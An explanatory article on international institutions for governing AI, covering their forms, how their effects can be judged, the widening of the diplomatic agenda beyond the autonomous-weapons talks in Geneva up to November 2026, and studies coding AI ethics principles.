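# International institutions for governing AI beyond autonomous weapons

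## What international AI institutions are and how their effects can be judged

International institutions for governing artificial intelligence (AI) are the arrangements through which governments, often with companies and researchers, try to agree on how people should build and use AI. A few have a headquarters, a budget and staff, while others are just a text that states have endorsed or a meeting that some government hosts every year or so. Most are young. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019, and states signed the agreement to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) only in July 2026.

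The older diplomatic conversation was about lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. This is a working definition. According to *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), states have not agreed on a common one, and such a weapon need not contain AI. Since 2014 states have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that a single objecting state can therefore block a decision in the CCW, whereas a majority can carry one in the UN General Assembly. By November 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United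 States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the meeting settled for two more years of work on an instrument of uncertain legal status. Consensus does give military powers less reason to stay away, because nobody can outvote them.

### The forms an institution can take

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes vertical regulation, which covers one application of AI, from horizontal regulation, which covers AI across many fields. Rules for autonomous weapons would be vertical. For horizontal regulation, governments have tried at least seven forms of institution, which differ in legal force, membership and function.

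| Form | Example | Legal force | Who belongs | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | OECD AI Principles (2019); UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Not binding | Member states of the parent organization | Common values for laws and company policies |
| Treaty | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Binds each party that ratifies it | States and the EU | Legal duties |
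| Standing organization | WAICO (2026) | Founding agreement binds its members | Any state that the members admit | Continuous cooperation, with staff and a budget |
| Summit series | The AI summits that began in the UK in 2023 | Not binding | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations and pledges |
| Scientific panel | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Makes no rules | Individual experts | Assessment of the evidence |
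| Standards body | IEEE, a professional association of engineers | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes a standard compulsory | Engineers, firms, other specialists | Technical specifications |
| Network of national agencies | AI safety institutes that test models together | None of its own; each agency keeps its powers at home | Government bodies from a limited group of countries | Shared testing methods |

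In the table, a technical standard is a published specification, usually voluntary, of how an organization should build, test or manage a product or process. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches how to test them. Some have other names, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Most of what these institutions produce is soft law, meaning agreed rules or principles that are not legally binding, such as recommendations, declarations and codes of conduct. Treaties and statutes are hard law. Much of soft law's appeal is that it is quicker to make. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, argues that a treaty will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so progress has to start with non-binding declarations.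 Tallberg and colleagues point out that documents that began as non-legal texts can nevertheless come to have real influence in dealings between states.

A treaty is hard law, but signing one does not yet bind a state or the EU to carry it out. They become bound by ratifying it, a formal act that often follows a vote in parliament. Ratification can come long after signature. The EU signed the convention of the Council of Europe (a human rights organization separate from the EU) on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and the database lists no ratification by either.

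The effects of a binding agreement depend a good deal on its procedural clauses, and WAICO's founding agreement is an example. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined the agreement, which 29 states signed in Shanghai. It sets up a Secretariat and a decision-making Council. The Council seeks consensus first, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision, so no member has the veto that Russia used in Geneva. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership. With 29 members that means 20 states, of which 14 could decide for everyone (Magliveras puts the number at 13, apparently by not rounding up the quorum). The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so an early start is likely, though a large organization may not follow. Magliveras sees a danger in the low threshold, because in an organization of three, two members form a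 quorum and one vote in favour might be enough, at least if the other member abstained. By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had decided to ratify, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*.

Every choice of membership involves a trade-off. An institution can be universal, like the UN, limited to a few governments that share values or capabilities, or open to companies and civil society groups as well as governments. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) examines the trade-offs for a body that coordinates the efforts of others. The more members it admits, the longer they take to reach a common understanding they can act on. If it admits only a few, they may settle on approaches that suit them but harm people in countries that aren't represented. Founders also gain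 a first-mover advantage, since they choose the early direction and write the procedures for joining. Members with more resources can dominate the common position, or hedge by taking part in several such bodies.

The Carnegie Endowment paper distinguishes four functions: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, spreading access to AI's benefits, and protecting collective security. Spreading access includes capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills, computing power, data or institutions to use and govern AI. Capacity-building is prominent among WAICO's stated functions, which the agreement limits to civilian AI. Institutions for collective security are the least developed. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, but no institution in the table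 has an international power to inspect AI developers.

Together, these bodies form a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with none in charge of the others. Climate is a better comparison for AI than trade, which has a central institution in the World Trade Organization. In climate governance, a framework convention, a separate treaty on the ozone layer, a scientific panel, several funds, and coalitions of cities and banks operate side by side. Tallberg and colleagues summarize research on other regime complexes, which has found that old rules shape new ones, that states choose whichever forum suits them, and that parallel negotiations produce rules that clash. Whether a single body would do better has long been disputed, and this is hard to settle without a way to tell whether any of these bodies has an effect.

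### Output, outcome and impact

An institution can have effects at three levels. Output is what it produces, such as texts, meetings, reports and signatures. Outcome is a change in behaviour that the institution causes. Impact is a change in the underlying problem, such as fewer people harmed.

Output is the easiest to measure, so most of the available numbers describe it. Using a Council of Europe inventory, Tallberg and colleagues counted 166 AI initiatives by international organizations and 154 by national authorities between 2015 and 2021. These counts are good evidence that AI governance had become international, but they do not show whether anyone built or used an AI system differently.

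Suppose a company at an AI summit signs a pledge to publish a safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds one. If the policy appears on the company's website six months later, what has the summit achieved?

The output is the pledge and the list of signatories, both of which existed by the end of the summit. The company wrote the policy, so it is not an output of the summit. Publishing it is behaviour, which counts as an outcome if the pledge brought it about. Publication alone is a minor outcome. Actually running the tests would be a more substantial one, and holding back a profitable model that fails them would be more substantial still. Impact would mean that the world is safer than it would otherwise have been. Even holding back a model does not guarantee that, because the tests may miss the ability that matters,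 or customers may move to a less careful competitor.

### Would the company have published anyway?

Showing that the pledge caused the policy is the hard part. The pledge's effect is the difference between what the company did after signing and what it would have done had it never signed. Nobody can observe what it would have done, which is called the counterfactual, so every claim about an institution's effect includes a guess about it, even if the guess is unstated.

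Some details can improve a guess about whether the pledge influenced the company's policy. If the company had circulated a draft before anyone proposed the pledge, the summit affected at most the timing. The policy's wording is more useful than dates. If it includes an unusual, burdensome element of the pledge that the company had previously resisted, that is fairly strong evidence of influence, whereas a policy made of generalities is consistent with almost any explanation. Staff who took part can describe what led to the decision, but people who spent months on a summit have a reason to think it mattered. A new law, a demand from a large customer or a rival's policy during those six months could also have produced the same document.

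Comparing companies that signed with companies that did not can mislead if some signatories already had a policy. In an invented example, 16 companies sign and 10 do not. A year later, 12 of the 16 signatories (75%) and 3 of the 10 others (30%) have a policy, a gap of 45 percentage points. But 9 of the signatories, and none of the others, had published theirs before the summit. Among companies that started without a policy, 3 of 7 signatories (43%) and 3 of 10 non-signatories (30%) went on to publish one. That gap is 13 points, and it would have disappeared if one fewer signatory had published.

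That example shows selection, because the companies readiest to sign were already doing what the pledge required. States similarly tend to ratify treaties when their domestic law already complies, since ratifying then requires the least change. Statistical adjustment can remove the part of the difference due to factors researchers can measure, such as earlier policies, but not the part due to willingness. The comparison can also understate the pledge's effect, because if the pledge makes safety policies normal, companies that never signed may publish them too.

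The effect could even be negative. Tallberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that some private companies commit to non-binding ethical guidelines while circumventing regulation, a practice known as ethics washing. If our imaginary pledge persuaded a parliament not to pass a law that would have demanded more, its net effect would be negative even if every signatory complied fully.

Impact is even harder to judge when the harm is rare. Suppose some kind of AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year and an institution halves this to 1%, which would be a great success. The chance of ten years with no disaster is about 82% without the institution and about 90% with it, so a decade with no disaster is almost no evidence about whether the institution worked. Impact is easier to judge for common harms, such as fraud or wrongful refusals of welfare benefits, if someone records how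 often they happen.

### The claims in dispute and the evidence that bears on them

Several claims about international AI institutions compete in the literature and in diplomacy:

- Soft law gradually hardens, as states grow used to a set of principles and then write them into statutes and treaties.
- Voluntary pledges change little, because signatories promise mainly what they already do or were about to do.
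- Overlapping bodies waste effort and let states shop for the friendliest forum; or, on the opposite view, they are useful experiments, and several modest attempts teach more than one grand one.
- Exclusive clubs lack legitimacy, because people in the excluded countries live with rules that their governments had no part in writing.
- Great-power rivalry decides the result, so that an institution of any design achieves only what the United States and China will tolerate.

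These claims are not all mutually exclusive. Pledges might change little for five years and then supply the wording of a law. The rivalry claim is the most sweeping, because if it is right, the others matter little. It is one of several explanations based on power. Tallberg and colleagues also describe explanations based on interests, in which states build institutions to solve shared problems, such as not knowing what the others are doing, and explanations based on ideas, in which norms spread and change what governments want. The power explanation would have difficulty accounting for a state that joins a body against its short-term advantage, but such cases are hard to identify because an outsider can nearly always think of some advantage.

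Several kinds of evidence are available, and each reaches a different level of effect. Diplomatic records show who proposed what and which words were dropped from a draft, including the effect of Russia's objection in the CCW, but they show less about motives or informal agreements between delegates. By comparing texts, researchers can establish that a national law repeats a phrase from the OECD's principles, but not that its drafters would have chosen different rules without the OECD. Treaty databases give only the exact dates of signature and ratification. A close study of one institution can trace the steps from a meeting to a decision, so it comes closest to explaining how an effect arose, but it covers only one case. Compliance checks compare promises with conduct. They measure outcomes, but a score of 80% means little unless researchers know what the score would have been without the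 promise.

Technical studies address narrower questions, such as whether two national agencies get the same result when they test the same model. If they do not, an agreement that relies on their tests has a problem whatever its legal form. Maps of membership show who is absent, which helps in assessing legitimacy and rivalry. Theory and historical comparisons, such as with nuclear arms control, can suggest which designs are worth trying, but the comparisons depend on how closely AI resembles the earlier case.

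Nobody has tested the effect of any of these institutions in a controlled experiment. A researcher would have to assign states to a treaty, or companies to a pledge, by lottery, and no government would agree to that. The samples would also be too small, since there are fewer than 200 states and only a handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These companies also watch one another closely, so a pledge could influence even the companies that the lottery left out.

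## Diplomatic records: how the agenda widened beyond autonomous weapons

For about ten years, diplomats working on international security discussed AI almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons and at the CCW's meetings in Geneva. In *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook 2024, Boulanin argues that this changed in 2023. The diplomatic records support that claim for security policy, but they give much less support to the broader claim that AI governance in general grew out of the weapons talks, because a separate civilian track had been running since at least 2019.

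### The weapons talks in Geneva

The subject of autonomous weapons reached the UN through its human rights work. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". *Benchmark I*, a 2026 review by Afina and Mannsperger from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the report as the catalyst for the UN's discussions. Later in 2013 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the CCW's five-yearly review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts open to all members. The group began work in 2017 and has led the talks since.

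Its best-known product is a list of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW adopted in 2019. Most restate existing obligations. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies in full to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for what the weapons do, and states should check that a new weapon is legal. The last principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the issue, which governments could cite to oppose taking the subject to another forum.

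The mandates that states gave their experts show how slowly the talks moved. In 2013, states asked them "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. By December 2021, the experts were to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the group's report in UN (2022). In November 2023, states asked them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in UN, 2025), which left the instrument's legal status open.

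Every year, delegates had much the same disputes over whether the outcome should be binding or voluntary, whether they needed a definition before negotiations could start, and whether ethics counted or only law. Boulanin writes that long-time observers of the March 2023 session would have struggled to avoid a sense of déjà vu. Yet most states by then supported a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit all the others. The group's Brazilian chair, Flávio Soares Damico, therefore came to the May session with an ambitious draft report, which delegates spent five days cutting down.

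| Subject | The chair's draft, May 2023 | Main objections | What the states adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the weapons are | Systems that, once activated, identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention | China found this unclear; Russia wanted more discussion first | Nothing |
| Which uses to rule out | Those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and control | Russia wanted to delete the sentence; the US opposed a stricter version | States must not use weapons that are incapable of complying with humanitarian law |
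| Control | People in charge must be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable the system | The US and UK said humanitarian law does not require this | Control is needed to uphold the law, without the word "human" |
| Accountability | A responsible chain of command, clear attribution of responsibility, training, and investigation of incidents | Russia called these matters for each state; India opposed the rules on responsibility and incidents | Training only |

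As Boulanin observes, the adopted sentence on prohibited uses is close to a tautology, since it tells states not to use weapons that are already unlawful. Another passage of the draft would have required systems to be reliable, explainable and traceable. The US and the UK were among the states that most resisted these words, although both had already adopted similar principles for their own armed forces. They argued that the terms had no basis in existing humanitarian law. Austria and Mexico replied that the CCW exists to develop that law. A government's refusal in Geneva is therefore weak evidence of its practice at home, and may only mean that it does not want other states to have a legal claim on that practice.

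The final report kept an outline of the two-tier approach, but the experts could not agree on what to do next. The US thought the current mandate still left work to do, while Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument. The annual meeting of CCW states settled on the "elements" wording six months later. A Dutch government briefing describes the new mandate as the group's first three-year mandate, with a report due at the end of 2026 and a request to finish a year early if possible.

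### The new forums of 2023

By the time Damico's draft went to the delegates, governments had already begun discussing military AI elsewhere. On 15 and 16 February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. It covered everything armed forces might do with AI, including command and control, logistics, maintenance, personnel management, and search and rescue. Representatives of 80 governments attended, some of them ministers. Including companies, academics and campaigners, there were about 2,500 participants, compared with roughly 200 at a session of the CCW's expert group. The programme included a wargame, an academic forum, an online talk show and product demonstrations. An event of this kind will always draw more people than a drafting committee, so the attendance figures measure little more than attention.

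At the end, 57 of the 80 governments endorsed a non-binding "call to action". Its main practical element was a global commission on military AI. According to Afina and Mannsperger, the commission had 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers, all serving in a personal capacity, and issued its guidance in September 2025. The commission held that existing international law applies to military AI, so the rules don't have to be written from scratch.

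At the summit, the US presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it had prepared with a few other countries. The declaration is also non-binding and sets out parameters for developing, deploying and using military AI. Within two days, there were two sets of principles on the subject, with different sponsors. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) reports that China, Russia and Israel had not endorsed the American declaration by September 2024.

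The UK, which held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council, arranged the Council's first formal session on AI for 18 July. Members talked mostly about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and its misuse for political ends. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned about disinformation and hate speech, and announced an advisory body on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that the same civilian systems could help someone develop biological weapons, and that states should not leave their development to the private sector alone. The session also covered military uses, particularly the danger of AI in nuclear command and control.

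Russia questioned whether the Security Council was relevant to AI risks and said that the CCW was the right place to discuss military AI. Russia's ability to block decisions in the CCW can't fully explain this position, because it also has a veto in the Council. The Council nevertheless returned to the topic in November 2026, when it held a high-level debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross argued there that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

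States also took the discussion of autonomous weapons beyond Geneva in 2023. Costa Rica, the Philippines, and Trinidad and Tobago each held a regional conference on them. On 1 November, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution proposed by Austria and other states. The vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. In the resolution, states put the weapons on the agenda of future Assembly sessions and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. They also recorded concerns that a humanitarian convention is poorly suited to addressing, such as an arms race, a lower threshold for going to war, and armed groups acquiring the technology.

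The agreement was narrower than the 164 to 5 vote suggests. The US, the UK and France voted in favour only on condition that the text named the CCW's expert group as the main forum. Boulanin reads their support as an admission that the stakes were too high to let the CCW become a "single point of failure", an engineering term for a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. A less flattering reading is that they gave up very little, since they had agreed to a report and an agenda item and kept the serious talks in a forum where each of them could block the result.

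### One agenda or two?

On the day of that vote, governments and AI companies were meeting at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on the safety of frontier AI. The British hosts had left out military uses, and Boulanin notes that observers saw this as a way to avoid competing with the CCW and the Security Council. He includes both events in his account of 2023, but the summit arguably also belongs to a separate series of initiatives that began with the OECD's principles of 2019 and UNESCO's recommendation of 2021. The international AI initiatives that Tallberg and colleagues counted all date from 2021 or earlier, so any monopoly the CCW had applied only to diplomats who worked on peace and security.

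Most later texts cover either civilian or military AI, and different bodies usually handle each, which suggests that a single agenda did not simply grow wider. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two prominent resolutions on AI, one on sustainable development and one on capacity-building, and Afina and Mannsperger point out that the preambles of both exclude the military domain. WAICO's founding agreement also covers only civilian AI, while REAIM covers only military AI. States seem to have divided the subject on purpose, perhaps because they can agree more easily on AI in areas such as health and education when they don't also have to consider military targeting.

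There is, however, some evidence of contact between the military and civilian discussions of AI. The Security Council discussed chatbots and nuclear command in the same meeting. The words "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable" in Damico's draft came from general principles for responsible AI, so ideas were crossing over even where institutions were not. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that documents from bodies as different as the OECD, NATO and REAIM shared the assumptions that AI opens a new epoch, is inevitable, and brings both opportunities and risks. This last finding is weak evidence of contact, because the same three ideas were common in newspapers at the time.

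Natorski also describes how governments adapted by adding AI to the agendas of existing organizations and by creating new forums devoted solely to AI. Both happened on each side of the divide, as one would expect of two agendas developing in parallel.

The security agenda is probably best described as having widened until it overlapped with an existing civilian one. The overlap is clearest in the fear that someone could use a civilian model to build a weapon or mount an attack. That fear, which did not involve autonomous weapons, concerned the Security Council in July 2023 and the Bletchley summit that November. The purely military agenda also widened. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first specifically on AI in the military domain, and asked for views on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Afina and Mannsperger list command and control,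 intelligence, logistics, training and cyber operations among the uses it covers. The secretary-general reported in mid-2025, and the Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution that December.

The CCW lost its exclusive position in 2023, but Boulanin acknowledges that it remained the centre of the talks on autonomous weapons.

### Why it happened in 2023

Common explanations for the wider agenda are the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the open letter of March 2023, frustration with the consensus rule, and the ambition of certain governments to lead. Comparing dates helps a great deal in deciding between these explanations.

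The REAIM summit in The Hague grew out of the Dutch parliament's decision in 2021 that its government should take a leading role in setting norms for military AI, so ChatGPT, which came later, cannot have caused it. At most, the excitement over chatbots that winter raised attendance. Five weeks after the summit, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, and many prominent figures in AI called in an open letter for a six-month pause on "giant" AI experiments. Other experts disputed the letter's premises or doubted that a pause could work, and the argument kept AI risk in the newspapers for months.

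ChatGPT and the letter are, however, good explanations for the Security Council session. Boulanin regards the session as partly a result of them, and its focus on generative AI is consistent with that view, as is the UK's June 2023 announcement of the Bletchley summit. Without them, a war, an election or another public controversy might still have brought AI to the Council eventually, but members probably would not have spent so much of the session on chatbots.

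In one hand-coded list of AI regulatory events between 2015 and 2025, the rate rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month afterwards. Those rates represent roughly 14 events in the eight years before and 37 in the three years after, so the result depends on a small number of decisions about what to include. Tallberg and colleagues used a much broader definition and counted an average of almost four initiatives a month, about 25 times the rate in the hand-coded list for a largely overlapping period. A researcher who used the broader definition might find a smaller jump, or none.

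Even if the jump were solid, its cause would be unclear. Laws take years to write, and some of those counted as events after 2022 were well under way before then. The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Statistical tests on the hand-coded data could not establish whether public attention leads to regulation or whether attention, AI capabilities and new laws were all rising together. Most of the events were also domestic, so they provide little evidence about diplomats.

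A change to the AI Act is more persuasive evidence of ChatGPT's influence than the monthly rates. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, and European legislators added a chapter on them after ChatGPT became popular. It is difficult to think of another reason for adding it then. But ChatGPT changed the content of a law that was already in progress, which is a smaller effect than putting AI on the agenda.

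Frustration with consensus best explains the General Assembly vote, which would probably have taken place even if ChatGPT had never existed. Several states had warned for years that they would take the issue elsewhere if the expert group kept achieving too little. The group produced its slimmed-down report in May 2023, and Austria and its partners introduced their resolution in October. The states that voted no or abstained overlap with those that had opposed new rules in the CCW, as we would expect if the resolution was a way around them.

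The Dutch pursuit of leadership is unusually well documented because parliament instructed the government to seek it. The evidence for the UK is weaker. Commentators attributed the Bletchley summit to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's wish to present the country as an important player in AI, which is plausible, but commentators often explain summits this way. Ambition can explain which countries hosted summits and when, but not why 80 governments accepted the invitation to The Hague.

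These explanations mostly apply to different events, so no single one has to account for the whole year. The military strand had its own causes, which predated ChatGPT. ChatGPT and the letter seem to have added civilian technology to the agenda and brought in ministers and heads of government who had never taken much interest in the expert group in Geneva.

### Support for the military summits after The Hague

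Boulanin attended the first REAIM summit and heard three kinds of complaint. Campaigners disliked the emphasis on military benefits and the arms companies showing their products. Some government representatives said a small, mainly Western group had drafted the call to action and circulated it too late for others to study. Several observers found the text weak because it went no further than the 11 principles the CCW had adopted four years earlier.

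Given the complaint about drafting, the number of endorsements is better read as the number of governments that did not object. The organizers listed every participating state as an endorser unless it opted out, as India, Brazil and South Africa did. Others among the 57 may have been enthusiastic, or may not have received instructions from their capitals in time.

South Korea, the next host, responded to the criticism by announcing regional consultations for 2024, and Singapore co-hosted those for Asia in February. The second summit took place in Seoul that September, with delegates from more than 90 countries. Its "Blueprint for Action" applies to all military uses of AI and names some neglected in the earlier debate, including decision-support systems (software that advises commanders), electronic warfare and the nuclear domain. It also acknowledges that AI could make it easier to start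 a war or harder to stop one from escalating.

According to the Carnegie Council, 61 countries endorsed the Blueprint and about 30 of the governments present did not. China, which had endorsed the call to action in 2023, was not among the 61. In The Hague, 71% of the participating governments were listed as endorsing, compared with about two-thirds in Seoul. The opt-out rule inflates the Hague figure, so support may not have declined, but better consultation did not bring the broad increase it was supposed to.

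Consultation did not strengthen the Blueprint's content either. The Carnegie Council's article describes the text as the lowest common denominator, citing statements such as that AI applications "should be ethical and human centric". Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR defended the slow pace, arguing that many countries would refuse to engage if the process went too fast. That may be right, but 30 governments turned down even this text. They were not necessarily indifferent to the issue. Chinese representatives, for example, privately expressed concern in a side session about the use of AI in Gaza by Israel, which had endorsed neither summit's document.

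A third summit followed in Spain in February 2026, again after regional consultations. Afina and Mannsperger report that states in those consultations raised doubts about whether a forum outside the UN can last. REAIM's hosts decide whom to invite, so membership is not universal, and each summit needs a country to volunteer as host. South Korea's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament has described the summits as an incubator for ideas and gradual norm development. On that view, whether the summits continue matters less than whether the UN takes up what they produce. The General Assembly's resolution on military AI came three months after the Seoul summit and has much the same scope as the Blueprint, which suggests that the UN may have done so. Evidence that a REAIM text had changed any armed force's practice would be a much stronger sign of influence, but there does not seem to be any.

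### The decision of 21 November 2026

Meanwhile, the CCW's experts had been working through their three-year mandate. The rest of the CCW was nearly idle. Its annual meeting of member states in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In December 2025 the chair of the expert group circulated a draft of possible elements. WILPF, a women's peace organization that follows the talks, reports that the number of states in favour of negotiating on the basis of this draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. On 4 September the experts adopted their final report by consensus, according to a UN transcript. This was a real achievement after years of deadlock, and it left the review conference in November to decide what to do with the report.

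Over the next ten weeks the proposals became steadily less demanding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol is the CCW's form of binding law, and five already exist, including one on blinding lasers. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in the General Assembly's committee (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support was almost exactly the same as in 2023, but three years of overwhelming majorities had made no difference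 in Geneva.

At the conference, the US preferred voluntary norms and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that delegates then argued for hours over a few words. They finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. States gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an international instrument. They kept to Schialer's timetable but did not commit to his protocol, because they put off choosing the instrument's legal form until after the drafting.

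Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant step forward. One diplomat from a country that wanted binding rules told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue outside the CCW, and some former military officials think states should be prepared to consider doing so. A separate process could use the existing majority in the General Assembly, though the states that build most of these weapons might well stay out.

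The new mandate is a smaller advance than it sounds. The experts were already supposed to "elaborate" something in 2021, but then it was "possible measures" and five years later it is an instrument. The CCW will have to agree on the instrument's legal form by consensus, so any government that dislikes the draft in 2028 can still prevent it from becoming binding.

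## Text analysis: what the ethics principles say and where they spread

While delegates in Geneva argued over autonomous weapons, companies, ministries and professional bodies were publishing lists of principles for AI in general. These lists make up much of the civilian track. Researchers have studied them mostly by reading large numbers of them, which can show what the lists have in common and sometimes who copied from whom, but not whether anyone followed them.

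### How researchers code a document

Coding a document means attaching a short label to each relevant passage, grouping the labels under broader principles, and counting them. If a guideline tells banks to let customers contest an automated refusal, a coder might label the passage "challenge" and then has to decide which principle it belongs to. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put "challenge" under justice and fairness. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers it under transparency, since people need information before they can contest a decision. Both choices are reasonable, but they lead to different counts for each principle.

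Jobin and her co-authors at ETH Zurich carried out the founding study in this field. They searched four web pages that collect links to guidelines, Google results, and the references of documents they had already found. They kept documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek that took an ethical position on AI, and had 84 when they stopped on 23 April 2019. One researcher labelled the relevant passages. Of the 3,457 labels, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted these into 11 families.

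| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Some of the labels in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% | Safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Personal or private information |
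| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% | Well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, though five appear in more than half. The ranking partly reflects how labels were grouped into principles. Justice covers more than a dozen labels and trust only one, so a document had many more ways to count as mentioning justice.

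How often a principle appears also depends on the sample. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, chose 22 prominent guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in 77% of them and transparency in 68%. In a third study, of 36 documents, Fjeld and colleagues found privacy in 97%, while Jobin's team had found it in 56%. The same few principles come near the top each time, which is good evidence that they were widely shared, but the exact percentages mean little.

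Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, objected that earlier studies had favoured well-known documents. They pooled two public collections, searched for more, and coded 200 documents from 37 countries. They report at least 17 principles, but their coders started from a list of 17 themes taken from earlier work, which the team later refined. It is therefore hard to know how much of the agreement comes from the documents rather than the list. Their sample does improve coverage. The 84 documents reviewed in 2019 included none from an individual African or South American country, while the US and the UK together had issued 34. Wider coverage also makes the consensus look less complete. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) lists the principles that individual countries follow, and transparency, the most common principle in the 2019 review, is missing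 for both Chile and South Africa.

### Agreement on words

The counts show that authors used the same words. Jobin's team also read the passages behind the counts and found that the authors disagreed about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

Transparency, for example, required an organization to disclose its source code, its use of data, the limitations of its system or its investments in AI, depending on the document. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it named developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". Some recommendations would conflict in practice. Removing bias may require larger and more diverse collections of personal data, which are harder to build when people have more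 control over their data.

Governments have differed in the same way. Corrêa's team repeats two examples about privacy from Fjeld and colleagues. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards mentioned that AI could obtain more information about people than they had consented to share, while an Indian discussion paper from the same year called for making the population aware enough to give effective consent. A coder who recorded only which principles each document mentions would mark "privacy" for both and miss this difference.

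*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among international institutions. It covered 13 documents from 2018 to 2025, eight from EU bodies and the rest from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six of the 13 by hand and identified 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The team then ran all 13 through a topic model, software that groups sentences with similar meanings and lists each group's typical words. Two people then named each group, or topic. The EU documents had 100 topics and the others had 58, with 26 topics common to both sets.

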